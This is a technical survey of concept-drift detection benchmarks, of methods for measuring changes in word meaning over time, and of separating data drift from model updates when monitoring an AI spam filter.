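In the electricity data that Webb and colleagues studied, three of the five inputs were constant until 2 May 1997, when they suddenly began to vary. The map showed which inputs changed and when, but the reason came from a history of the Australian electricity industry, which recorded that a trial of trading between states began that day. Webb and colleagues did not have the calendar dates for the airline data, so they could only suggest weather or public holidays as reasons why the weekly pattern broke down.

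A sudden increase in emails about "Facebook support" could likewise come from a spam campaign, from a real security problem that led Facebook to write to its users, or from a change in how the mail server stores messages. In each case, the phrase might be the best predictor of whether an email is old or new, so methods that examine only inputs could all give the same explanation. But a filter should learn to reject the spam campaign and let the real warnings through, while a server change might require repairing the server without retraining the filter. To identify the cause, someone has to read some of the emails, check their labels and find out what happened on the day the change began.

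## How well detectors and adaptive models perform in tests

A history of the electricity industry confirmed that the Australian data changed on 2 May 1997. Few real streams have such a record, so on most of them nobody can tell a correct alarm from a false one. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial streams and choosing when the changes happen, but a detector that does well on artificial data may do badly on real data.

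### Flaws in the usual data

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the field had relied on about 15 real datasets. Often the only evidence that a dataset contains drift is that models get worse over time, which noisy data or a poorly fitted model can also cause.

A popular dataset of about a million poker hands should contain no drift, because the hands are in no particular order and any two stretches have the same distribution. However, MOA, a widely used software package for data streams, offers a version with the hands in a different order. A rule that always predicts the previous hand's label is right for 43% of hands in the original order and 75% in MOA's. Souza and colleagues could not tell whether the reordering was deliberate.

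The electricity data have a similar flaw, and far more experiments depend on them. The task is to predict whether the price will go up or down, using 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales. The label is "down" 58% of the time. If successive labels were independent, two in a row would agree with probability $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 = 0.51$. But Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* that prices rise and fall in long runs, so repeating the last label is right about 85% of the time. This is why the rule beat naive Bayes in Gower-Winter and colleagues' test without using any of the inputs.

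Žliobaitė then considered a detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the model discards what it has learned and predicts whichever label has been most common since, again ignoring the inputs. Its accuracy is 58% with no alarms and rises with the number of alarms, reaching 85% with an alarm after every example, when the model just repeats the last label. A useless detector can therefore look good on this stream by raising many alarms.

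Žliobaitė ran ten adaptive methods from MOA on the data, and only two beat the rule's 85.3%. Of 17 published results, 11 were below that figure and six were above it. One of those six, DDM's 89.6%, came from only part of the data.

Albert Bifet made the argument more generally in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), which shows that a procedure that detects nothing can still improve a model's accuracy. In Bifet's tests, rebuilding the model at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than every drift detector, according to Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*

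These warnings affect how to read earlier results. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), for instance, reports that adding a detector significantly improved accuracy on the electricity data, but its simple model ignores the dependence between successive prices. Researchers still use the data, sometimes more cautiously. *AIBL* (2026) tests predictions on them but gives no recovery times after drifts, because nobody has marked where the drifts are.

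### Insects with planned changes

Souza and colleagues built 11 streams to provide real data with known changes. An optical sensor records how insects fly past it, and the task is to identify the insects, some of which spread disease. Insects near the same trap share an environment, so their flight changes together when conditions change. Knowing which kind of insect has just arrived does little to help predict the next. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' tests, repeating the last label scored only 25.0% on an insect stream with abrupt changes and 15.9% on one with incremental changes, while Adaptive Random Forest scored 71.4% and 58.7%.

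The insect data also show why a stream needs timestamps. One species of mosquito stops flying at dawn and starts again at dusk. Without timestamps, the last record before dawn and the first after dusk look consecutive, so a change that took all day appears abrupt.

Souza and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a learner should forget old data at all. The check compares models trained separately on each concept with one model trained on all the concepts together. If the separate models do better on average, the same inputs probably need different answers at different times, and forgetting can help. Otherwise, the learner can safely keep all its data. The check works only if it is already known where one concept ends and the next begins.

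### Rankings that change with the test

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten detectors that never use labels. They excluded three that were too slow or depended on chance, and tested the other seven on eleven real streams. D3, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, and IBDD, which compares windows as images, performed best. But Gower-Winter and colleagues found that more alarms went with better results in this benchmark, among others, so a good score may come partly from frequent retraining.

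In June 2026, Khan and Sadaoui compared 11 single detectors and four ensembles. They tested them on six artificial streams, each with 40,000 examples and three drifts, and on two real streams, the electricity data and five days of network traffic. They scored the predictions by AUC. The table gives averages for methods that used Hoeffding trees.

| Method | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Real streams |
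|---|---|---|---|
| 11 single detectors (range) | 0.58–0.69 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy-Weighted Ensemble | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy Updated Ensemble | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dynamic Weighted Majority | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The ensembles have a large lead on artificial data, but the near-ties between single detectors show little about how well each detects drift. On four of the six artificial streams, trees with a single detector scored between 0.47 and 0.57, little or no better than chance, except with FTDD on abrupt drift. These streams have no noise, and Adaptive Random Forest scored at least 0.96 on all four, so the single models evidently failed to recover after drifts whichever detector they used. They may have had too little data to retrain on, since the window held only 50 examples. Khan and Sadaoui knew when the artificial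 drifts happened but did not report delays or false alarms. They also did not include a baseline that repeats the last label, an omission that matters for the electricity data.

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained a model on early data, froze it, and checked later batches for drift. On three artificial datasets with abrupt drift, ADWIN detected every drift in the first possible batch with no false alarms, while DDM and EDDM detected none. On the electricity data, though, DDM matched ADWIN when paired with three of the five models. Both flagged the week of 2 May 1997 and no earlier week. EDDM, two versions of HDDM and most of the detectors that compare distributions also flagged every earlier week. This may amount to only two false alarms each, because only about two weekly batches came before the change.

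They also used the airline data, treating Friday as the start of a drift and counting any alarm on Wednesday or Thursday as false. ADWIN with naive Bayes detected the change on Friday with one false alarm. Every other detector that detected it on Friday had also raised alarms on both Wednesday and Thursday. But Webb and colleagues' drift maps showed that the mix of flights changed a lot from day to day, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

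Cerqueira and colleagues inserted known changes into real data. They first shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift. Then, from a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, they relabeled one class, reordered the features, dropped many examples of one class, or dropped examples with high values of one feature. They tested 14 detectors on seven datasets, with 50 runs for each kind of change in both abrupt and gradual form.

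Their main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of drifts that the detector catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table shows average F1 scores for abrupt drift. SEED is related to ADWIN and compares blocks of data, and ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs.

| Detector | High values dropped | Features reordered | Class made rarer | Class relabelled |
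|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| EWMA | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ABCD(X) was nearly perfect when the features changed places but useless when only the labels changed, because it never sees labels. The other scores look poor partly because each stream contained only one drift. A detector that catches it but also raises two false alarms has a recall of 1, a precision of one third and an F1 of only 0.5. But SEED caught only 58% of the abrupt relabellings. The GMA detector caught at least 97% of every kind of drift, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false. Most detectors did worse on gradual drifts.

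Shuffling also removes the runs and bursts that cause false alarms in practice, so these detectors might do worse on the original streams.

EWMA was among the worst detectors here, but it tied for best of the five process-control detectors in Khan and Sadaoui's comparison. ADWIN was perfect on artificial data with abrupt drift in Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' tests, but mediocre on altered real data in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests. A user choosing a detector should therefore give most weight to tests that resemble the intended use.

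### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than bad datasets. To compare the past with the present, a detector has to select some examples and divide them, and the drift it finds depends on how it divides them. They call this the window dilemma.

Their example is a quantity whose mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If it climbs at a constant rate, a cut in the middle gives averages of 2.5 and 7.5, the first too high for the start and the second too low for the end. A cut at step 90 gives 4.5 and 9.5, which describes the end better and the start worse. Wherever the cut falls, the averages differ by 5, half the true difference between the start and the end.

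They conclude that an alarm shows only that the chosen examples look different between the chosen groups. They call drift detection ill-posed because nobody can usually check whether an alarm on a real stream is correct.

### Ordinary forests against drift detectors

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran 22 methods on 11 streams to test whether detectors are worth having. The streams had between 1,600 and 581,012 examples each and included the electricity data, two insect streams, typing rhythms, weather records and images of buildings in Venice. They used default settings and prequential evaluation throughout.

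Three of the methods were ordinary random forests, which train on a fixed batch of data. One trained only at the start. Another retrained at fixed intervals on only the latest block of examples, and the third retrained at the same intervals on all the examples so far. The interval was 50 examples on eight streams, 500 on the insect streams and 5,000 on the largest stream. The table gives selected results, with accuracy in percent.

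| Method | Median rank | Electricity | Insects, abrupt | Insects, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | 2 | 88.3 | 71.4 | 58.7 |
| Forest retrained on everything | 3 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 55.0 |
| Forest retrained on latest block | 4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 58.4 |
| Naive Bayes with D3 | 9 | 86.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Naive Bayes reset at fixed intervals | 12 | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 14 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
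| Naive Bayes alone | 17 | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Repeat the last label | 22 | 84.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an online forest with no drift detector, also had a median rank of 3. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of detector.

The online forests had an advantage because they learned from every label immediately, whereas the ordinary forests waited for their next retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran both online forests, letting them update only when the ordinary forests did. Adaptive Random Forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on the electricity data, and from 89.4% to 69.7% on a stream of forest types in which neighbouring labels also tend to agree. On every stream, one of the two retrained ordinary forests now had the highest accuracy.

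The forest that kept all the data performed better on eight of the 11 streams. The forest that kept only the latest block performed better on the electricity stream and the two insect streams, which had planned changes. Discarding old data therefore helped on both streams with planned changes, but on only one of the other nine.

The results for naive Bayes were similarly split. Resetting the model at fixed intervals worked better than resetting it after DDM's alarms on nine streams, but worse by 7 and 13 percentage points on the two insect streams. Resets every 60 examples left too little data to learn to distinguish six kinds of insect using 33 features, whereas DDM triggered resets only when it detected possible drift. Resetting after D3's alarms worked better than fixed-interval resets on seven streams, including both insect streams.

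Gower-Winter and colleagues did not test an ordinary forest that retrains only after an alarm, so their results do not isolate the value of a detector. The gap between a retrained forest, at rank 3, and naive Bayes with DDM, at rank 14, mostly reflects the difference between a forest and naive Bayes.

### Is detection ill-posed?

Despite the window dilemma, whether drift exists is a factual question once someone has decided which period to examine and whether to count a regular cycle as drift. Hinder and colleagues define drift as the data's dependence on time, which can be tested without choosing a cut. In the example with the rising mean, every cut leaves a large difference, and most detectors would find it.

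Researchers can also trust a detector without checking each alarm. They can measure how often it catches changes they inserted, and some of the betting tests limit false alarms even when no one knows when drift occurred. Neither proves that a particular alarm on a real stream is correct, because inserted changes may not resemble real ones and the limits on false alarms hold only if the tests' assumptions are true.

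Gower-Winter and colleagues are more convincing when they say that an alarm alone is often of little use, because it does not show what changed or whether the change matters. For someone who only wants accurate predictions and gets every label promptly, regular retraining is a strong alternative.

Retraining on all past electricity data every 50 examples means about 900 rounds of training, which together process some 20 million examples, roughly 450 times as many as a single pass through the stream. Gower-Winter and colleagues retrained less often on the larger streams to save computing time. The forest that used only the latest block avoids most of this computation and doesn't require storing old data, and it still ranked fourth. But both forests needed a label for every example. A label-free detector can indicate when new labels are worth getting, though it will miss a change in the labels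 alone.

Some users also want an alarm because the change itself matters to them. Souza and colleagues give the examples of a fault in an industrial process and a burst of gamma rays from a dying star. A model that retrained every hour might adapt to the fault and keep predicting well while the machine broke down. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detection to show where and how data change, so that a learner can choose a suitable response.

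### What a fair test should measure

Many researchers still judge detectors by the accuracy of the models that use them. Komorniczak tested this practice with detectors that raise alarms at random, rebuilding the classifier after every alarm. Each artificial stream had 500 blocks of 200 examples and between 3 and 25 drifts. Higher accuracy correlated mainly with fewer missed drifts, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from any real drift. A researcher who selects a detector for accuracy may therefore choose one that raises far too many alarms.

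However, false alarms did unusually little harm in this design because the classifier learned nothing between alarms. A false alarm just replaced a model trained on one small block with another of the same kind. It would do much more harm to a model that had learned from thousands of examples. The relation also varied between data generators. It was weak for three of the seven, and in two of those three the drifts barely affected accuracy.

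A model's accuracy can improve during drift. In a simulation in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018), the true boundary between two classes rotates at a constant speed, and the model's error falls as it catches up with the boundary.

Cerqueira and colleagues and Komorniczak therefore recommend measures of the alarms themselves. Together with the problems in earlier tests, their proposals suggest that a fair test should report:

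- **Drifts caught:** the share that the detector flags before a deadline, counting several alarms for the same drift as one.
- **False alarms:** the number per 1,000 examples, including on streams with no drift.
- **Delay:** the time to detection as a fraction of the deadline. With a deadline of 2,500 examples, a delay of 500 scores 0.2.
- **Gain in accuracy:** the improvement over repeating the last label, retraining at fixed intervals, and random alarms at the same rate, using the same model and the same access to labels.
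- **Cost:** the labels used and the computing time. *Examining Computational Performance of Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) proposes measuring how much a detector adds to the running time of the system it monitors.

Researchers should also state how they chose each detector's settings. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned a detector on six of their datasets and tested it on the seventh, because settings tuned on the test data make a detector look better than it is. Most detectors improved with this tuning, and much of STEPD's high ranking was due to it. The Page-Hinkley test and EWMA charts did badly with or without it.

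## Measuring change in what words mean

The labels in a data stream are often words, such as "spam" or "bullying", and people can change what they mean by a word. "Nice" once meant foolish, and "boor" meant a peasant (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Evaluator*). *Lexical semantic change detection* is the task of automatically finding which words changed meaning between two periods, and by how much, using texts from each. Like many drift detectors, programs for this task compare an old window with a new one, but each window may cover fifty years, and each example is one use of a word in its sentence.

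### Turning words into vectors

These programs infer a word's meaning from the words around it, assuming that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Suppose "broadcast" appears near "seed" 40 times and near "music" twice in old books, but near "seed" 3 times and near "music" 50 times in newer ones. The pairs (40, 2) and (3, 50) are simple vectors for the word. A *word embedding* is a similar but usually much longer list of numbers that represents how a word is used.

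The usual way to compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine distance,

$$\delta(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. For the two "broadcast" vectors it is 0.89.

Raw counts give too much weight to words such as "the", which appear near everything. A common correction divides how often two words occur together by how often chance predicts they would, then replaces the count with the natural logarithm of that ratio, or with zero if the ratio is below 1. If chance predicts one pairing of "broadcast" and "seed" in 10 million and the texts contain one in 100,000, the ratio is 100 and the entry is about 4.6.

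A vector with one entry per context word may have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Researchers therefore compress the vectors to a few hundred numbers using singular value decomposition (SVD), or train a small network such as word2vec, which learns short vectors that predict a word's neighbours.

### Lining up two periods

The standard "static" method trains a separate set of embeddings on each period's texts, then measures how far each word has moved. However, directions in a compressed space are arbitrary, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the angles between words unchanged. Two training runs can therefore produce the same arrangement of words in different orientations.

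In this two-dimensional example, only "broadcast" has changed. It was 10° from "seed" and is now 10° from "music", but the second map also happens to be rotated by 70°.

| Word | Old direction | New direction | Distance before alignment | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | 0° | −70° | 0.66 | 0 |
| music | 90° | 20° | 0.66 | 0 |
| broadcast | 10° | 10° | 0 | 0.66 |

Only "broadcast" changed in meaning, but without alignment it appears to be the only word that stayed the same. Rotating the old map 70° clockwise moves "seed" and "music" to their positions in the new map and reveals the shift in "broadcast".

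Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, find the rotation by a method called orthogonal Procrustes. If the columns of $W_{old}$ and $W_{new}$ are the word vectors from the two periods, the method chooses

$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Q W_{old} - W_{new} \rVert_F,$$

the rotation (or reflection) that minimizes the total squared distance between each word's old and new vectors. The changed words affect the fit too. With only the three words above, the best rotation is about 48° instead of 70°, so "seed" and "music" would seem to have moved a little. With a thousand stable words and one changed word, the error is less than a tenth of a degree. The method therefore relies on most words keeping their meanings, and a change that moved most of the vocabulary the same way would partly disappear into the rotation.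 Two versions of a neural network can also differ by a rotation, so comparing their internal activations raises the same problem.

Hamilton and colleagues applied this method to texts in English, French, German and Chinese, covering up to 200 years. On a large collection of English books, word2vec got the direction right for all 28 known shifts they tested. They also used each method to list the ten words in English fiction that moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of word2vec's ten to be real changes of meaning, compared with four of SVD's. SVD's list included "male", which still meant the same but had begun to appear in discussions of gender equality. "Romance" made word2vec's list because some scanned novels had advertisements on their covers.

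### Laws that also held where nothing had changed

From these measurements, Hamilton and colleagues proposed two laws. The *law of conformity* is that frequent words change more slowly. The *law of innovation* is that words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer. They expressed both as power laws, with exponents between −1.24 and −0.30 for frequency and between 0.08 and 0.53 for the number of senses. Because they standardized the change scores before fitting, the exponents don't directly show how many times more slowly a common word changes than a rare one.

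A rare word can seem to change through chance alone, because its vector is estimated from only a few uses. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested how much of the first law this noise could explain. They shuffled a century of English fiction so that every "decade" contained text from all the decades, which removed any real change between them. With SVD embeddings, the correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real history and −0.747 in the shuffled one. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between words, frequency explained 67% of the variation in change scores in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. Adding the number of senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the effects may be real but are much smaller than reported.

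Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They knew that SVD makes common words look stable, so they based their laws on word2vec and started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. Dubossarsky and colleagues did most of their tests with SVD, but they report similar results for word2vec on random samples from a single year, where no change was possible. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes the debate over the laws as still open. Whether or not the laws hold, a change score means little without the score the same word would get if nothing had changed.

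### One vector for each use

A static embedding merges all of a word's senses into one vector. Researchers still use static methods on historical texts, and *A Computational Approach to Measuring Semantic Change in Sanskrit Literature* (2026) lists this merging among its limitations. Contextual methods instead run each sentence through a language model such as BERT, which produces a separate vector for each use of a word. "Cell" gets one vector in a sentence about a prison and another in a sentence about a phone.

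The program now has to compare two sets of vectors, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from the old period and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ from the new one. Average pairwise distance takes the mean distance between every old use and every new use:

$$\text{APD} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta(a_i,b_j).$$

Prototype distance first averages the vectors in each set, then takes the cosine distance between the two averages. Clustering sorts all the uses into groups that should correspond to senses and compares the groups' shares in each period. If those shares are $P$ and $Q$, and $M$ is their average, a common score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

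$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

*Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) adds a nearest-match measure. It takes the distance from each use of a word to the most similar use in the other period, averages these distances for each period, then averages the two results.

To compare the measures, suppose that all uses in one sense have the same vector and that different senses are perpendicular.

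| What happened to the word | Average pairwise | Prototype | Clustering | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common senses, no change | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gained a sense that makes up 5% of new uses | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Gained a sense that makes up half of new uses | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Replaced its only sense with a new one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Average pairwise distance gives a stable word with two equally common senses the same score as a word whose new sense now accounts for half its uses. Prototype distance almost completely misses a new sense that is still rare. The nearest-match measure can also show whether a word gained or lost a sense. In the second row, 5% of the new uses have no close match among the old ones, but every old use has a match among the new ones, so the word must have gained a sense. *Quantifying Lexical Semantic Shift via Unbalanced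 Optimal Transport* (2025) also matches uses across periods, and scores each use by whether its sense has become more or less common.

All these measures depend on vectors that reflect meaning more than topic or grammar. One way to get such vectors is to train a model on the *word-in-context* task, which is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The task needs no dictionary of senses. *XL-WiC* extended it from English to 12 more languages.

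Most models that judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences read both sentences together, so they don't produce a separate vector for each use that can be compared with others. *XL-LEXEME* (Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model that reads one sentence at a time, with the target word marked. To compare 100 old uses with 100 new ones, it reads 200 sentences, while a model that reads pairs would have to process 10,000 pairs.

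### SemEval-2020 Task 1

Researchers had no common test until *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition in English, German, Latin and Swedish. Each language had 31 to 48 target words and texts from two periods, such as 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 for English.

For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences and rated how closely the target word's meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). The organizers then grouped each word's uses so that, as far as possible, pairs rated 3 or 4 fell in the same group and pairs rated 1 or 2 in different groups, and they treated each group as a sense. Latin has no native speakers, so one annotator per Latin word compared its uses with dictionary definitions. The project took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours of work.

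The competition had two subtasks. In the first, programs had to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense. For the modern languages, a sense counted as gained or lost if it appeared at most twice in a sample of up to 100 uses from one period and at least five times in the sample from the other. In the second, programs ranked the words by how much the shares of their senses had changed. The German word "Eintagsfliege", for example, can mean a mayfly or a passing fad. One of its two main senses went from 12 uses to 85, and the other went from 45 to 6. Neither change met the threshold for a gained or lost sense, so the word counted as unchanged in the first subtask, but it had a high change score of 0.66 in the second.

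Thirty-three teams took part in SemEval-2020 Task 1. *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning system in the first subtask, which was to decide whether each word's meaning had changed. The system aligned two static spaces and compared each word's vectors by cosine. It was right on 68.7% of words on average, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". In English, it got 23 of 37 words right instead of 21. The best ranking, also from a static method, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.527 with the annotators' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

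Static methods beat contextual ones, which the organizers had not expected. This was possibly because the organizers had shuffled the sentences and reduced words to their dictionary forms, which removes information that contextual models normally use. But after the competition closed, Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, reported the best result on the ranking subtask with contextual embeddings.

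### Better scores on a small test

Later models improved the rankings considerably. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (Periti and Tahmasebi, 2024) compared models in eight languages on the same sentences that the annotators had judged. With average pairwise distance, XL-LEXEME had an average correlation of 0.751, compared with 0.449 for BERT. It scored 0.886 in English but only 0.231 in Latin. In English, GPT-4 did about as well as XL-LEXEME but cost much more.

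Average pairwise distance did best, which is odd because it can give a word a high change score just for having many senses. The benchmark may partly explain this result. In the SemEval data for English, German and Swedish, the annotators' change scores correlated with a word's number of senses at 0.72 to 0.75, so a measure that scores words with many senses highly would do well even when it had not detected change. Clustering would be more useful to a historian, because it can show which sense became more common, but it gave the least accurate rankings.

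In February 2026, Goworek and Dubossarsky reported an average correlation of 0.694 across seven languages, using XL-LEXEME and a version of their measure that pairs each old use with a different new one. In the same tests, average pairwise distance scored 0.635 and prototype distance 0.643. These figures aren't directly comparable with Periti and Tahmasebi's because the languages and sentences differed.

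Researchers can also prompt language models to judge meanings directly. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reports that this is promising, but that BERT-like models still detect change better, especially over short periods. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 annotate changes in scientific terms and found their judgements informative but not stable enough to replace human ones. But human annotators agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the models. The first paper's conclusion rests on tests of ChatGPT, and the second paper used models well behind the best available by September 2026, so neither shows what stronger models could do.

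The benchmark limits what we can conclude from any of these scores. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that, with 37 English words, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. They also found many errors in the texts, including uses of the verb "land" tagged as the noun. They found strong evidence that the German word "Seminar" had shifted from meaning a university department to meaning a course, but the official answers record no gain or loss of a sense for it. They suggest having language models make a first pass over more words and periods, with experts checking and correcting the results.

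### Searching a whole vocabulary

Someone monitoring a language has to search its vocabulary for words that have changed, rather than start with 37 chosen words. *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild* (Umarova, Lee and Kim, 2025) tested several methods on most of the vocabulary of an online forum for Liverpool football fans, comparing posts from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017. People then checked the 15 highest-scoring words for each method, excluding proper names. With BERT and prototype distance, only three of the 15 had changed meaning, compared with 14 of 15 on the SemEval English texts, where the periods are a century apart.

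A name can appear in new contexts and still refer to the same person. For example, fans discussed the footballer Fernando Torres in new contexts after he left Liverpool for Chelsea and later joined Atlético Madrid. Rare changes are hard to find even with a fairly good test. If 1% of 5,000 words have changed, and a method flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it flags about 290 words, of which only 40 have changed.

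Umarova and colleagues also tried filtering the words with a permutation test. The filter raised the number of real changes among the top 15 from three to eight, but it removed four of the 15 words that earlier annotators had rated as most changed.

### Concept creep

Psychologists have used similar measurements to study words for harm. Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the gradual broadening of concepts such as trauma, bullying and addiction. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, as when "bullying" came to include messages sent online. Vertical creep extends it to milder cases, as when people call a less severe event a trauma.

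*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) measures three aspects of a word's use. *Breadth* is the diversity of its contexts and should rise with horizontal creep. *Intensity* reflects how emotionally arousing the nearby words are, or how often people add intensifiers, and should fall with vertical creep. *Sentiment* is how positive or negative the nearby words are. Research has found that the concepts of addiction, bullying and trauma have broadened, but Baes and colleagues describe the findings on intensity as mixed, so the evidence for vertical creep is weaker.

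General change detectors may be poor at finding vertical creep. *LSC-Eval* (Baes, Merx and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write sentences with known changes in sentiment, intensity or breadth. Measures designed for each aspect detected the changes, but a leading general model of semantic change had trouble detecting the emotional ones.

Breadth is also difficult to interpret. Suppose 90% of articles that mention trauma concern war and 10% concern road accidents, and later the split becomes even. If the two topics have perpendicular vectors, the average distance between two articles rises from 0.18 to 0.50. But people may have counted the same events as traumas all along and just started writing more about accidents.

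In *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, Baes and Haslam (2026) found a real case of this kind in 109,940 uses of "schizophrenia" in US news from 1985 to 2025. Breadth rose significantly, but assigning the uses to senses showed no shift in the balance between senses. The word had spread to more contexts without changing its core meaning.

Researchers also disagree about whether concept creep is good or bad, and Baes and colleagues describe both harms and benefits. A broader idea of bullying can help children whose mistreatment adults used to ignore, but it might also lead people to treat ordinary quarrels as injuries.

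### Word use and the moral category

A collection of texts shows which incidents people describe as bullying. To find the boundary of the category, a researcher needs to know how likely people are to call a given incident bullying, including incidents that nobody wrote about. Suppose online incidents rise from 5% to 40% of the texts that mention bullying. Two quite different histories could produce this result:

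| | Online share of all incidents | Share of online incidents called bullying | Share of offline incidents called bullying | Online share of texts about bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history, before | 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| First history, after | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Second history, before | 40% | 4% | 50% | 5% |
| Second history, after | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

In the first history, children moved online but people judged each incident as they always had, which is virtual drift. In the second, children's behavior did not change, but people came to regard many more online incidents as bullying, which is real drift. Every method in this section that compares only the texts about bullying would give both histories the same score.

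A concept can also change without a change in how people use the word for it. If a legislature raises the age of consent from 16 to 18, people may go on using "consent" in the same kinds of sentences, even though 17-year-olds can no longer legally consent.

Asking people in different years about the same written descriptions of incidents would separate the two histories, because the inputs stay fixed. But their answers could still change only because their vocabulary did. People in both years might agree that an anonymous insult was cruel and that someone should have stopped it, while only the later group called it bullying. The survey therefore has to ask both what to call each act and whether it was wrong. Whether an AI system should follow a change in either answer is a separate question.

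## When the learner changes as well as the world

Keeping the inputs fixed, as a survey does when it repeats its questions, also helps in monitoring AI systems. Suppose a spam filter relies on a language model that its developer updates every few months. If the filter starts flagging more email, the cause could be a change in the email, the language model or both.

### Separating the two changes

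Many detectors monitor features that a neural network computes from the input. Write these features as

$$Z = f_t(X),$$

where $f_t$ is the network in use at time $t$. The distribution of $Z$ can change because the inputs $X$ changed, which is *world drift*, or because the network $f_t$ changed, which is *learner drift*. A detector that monitors only $Z$ cannot tell these apart. It can also miss both, for example if new spam raises the filter's scores and an update lowers them by the same amount.

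A crossed comparison runs the old and new models on both the old and new inputs. In this invented example, each figure is the share of emails that the filter flags.

| | Old emails | New emails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 9% |
| New model | 8% | 15% |

Ordinary monitoring would record only the rise from 5% to 15%. The other two cells show that the new emails alone add 4 points and the new model alone adds 3. The remaining $15 - 9 - 8 + 5 = 3$ points are an interaction, which appears only when both change. This could happen if the new model is stricter about parcel notices and parcel notices have become more common.

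The update adds 3 points on old emails but 6 on new ones, so a test set that nobody refreshes would understate its effect on current mail. Estimating the interaction, the 3-point difference between these effects, takes a fair amount of data. If the new model flags everything the old one flags and some more, testing on 1,000 old and 1,000 new emails gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. With 200 of each, the standard error is about 2.1 points, too large to distinguish the interaction from zero.

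The comparison requires stored inputs and a working copy of the old model. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, its saved answers on old emails can still be used to measure the 3 points from the update, but the other 7 could be any mixture of world drift and interaction. Flag rates also do not show which model is right. The extra flags might all be correct, and checking them requires labels.

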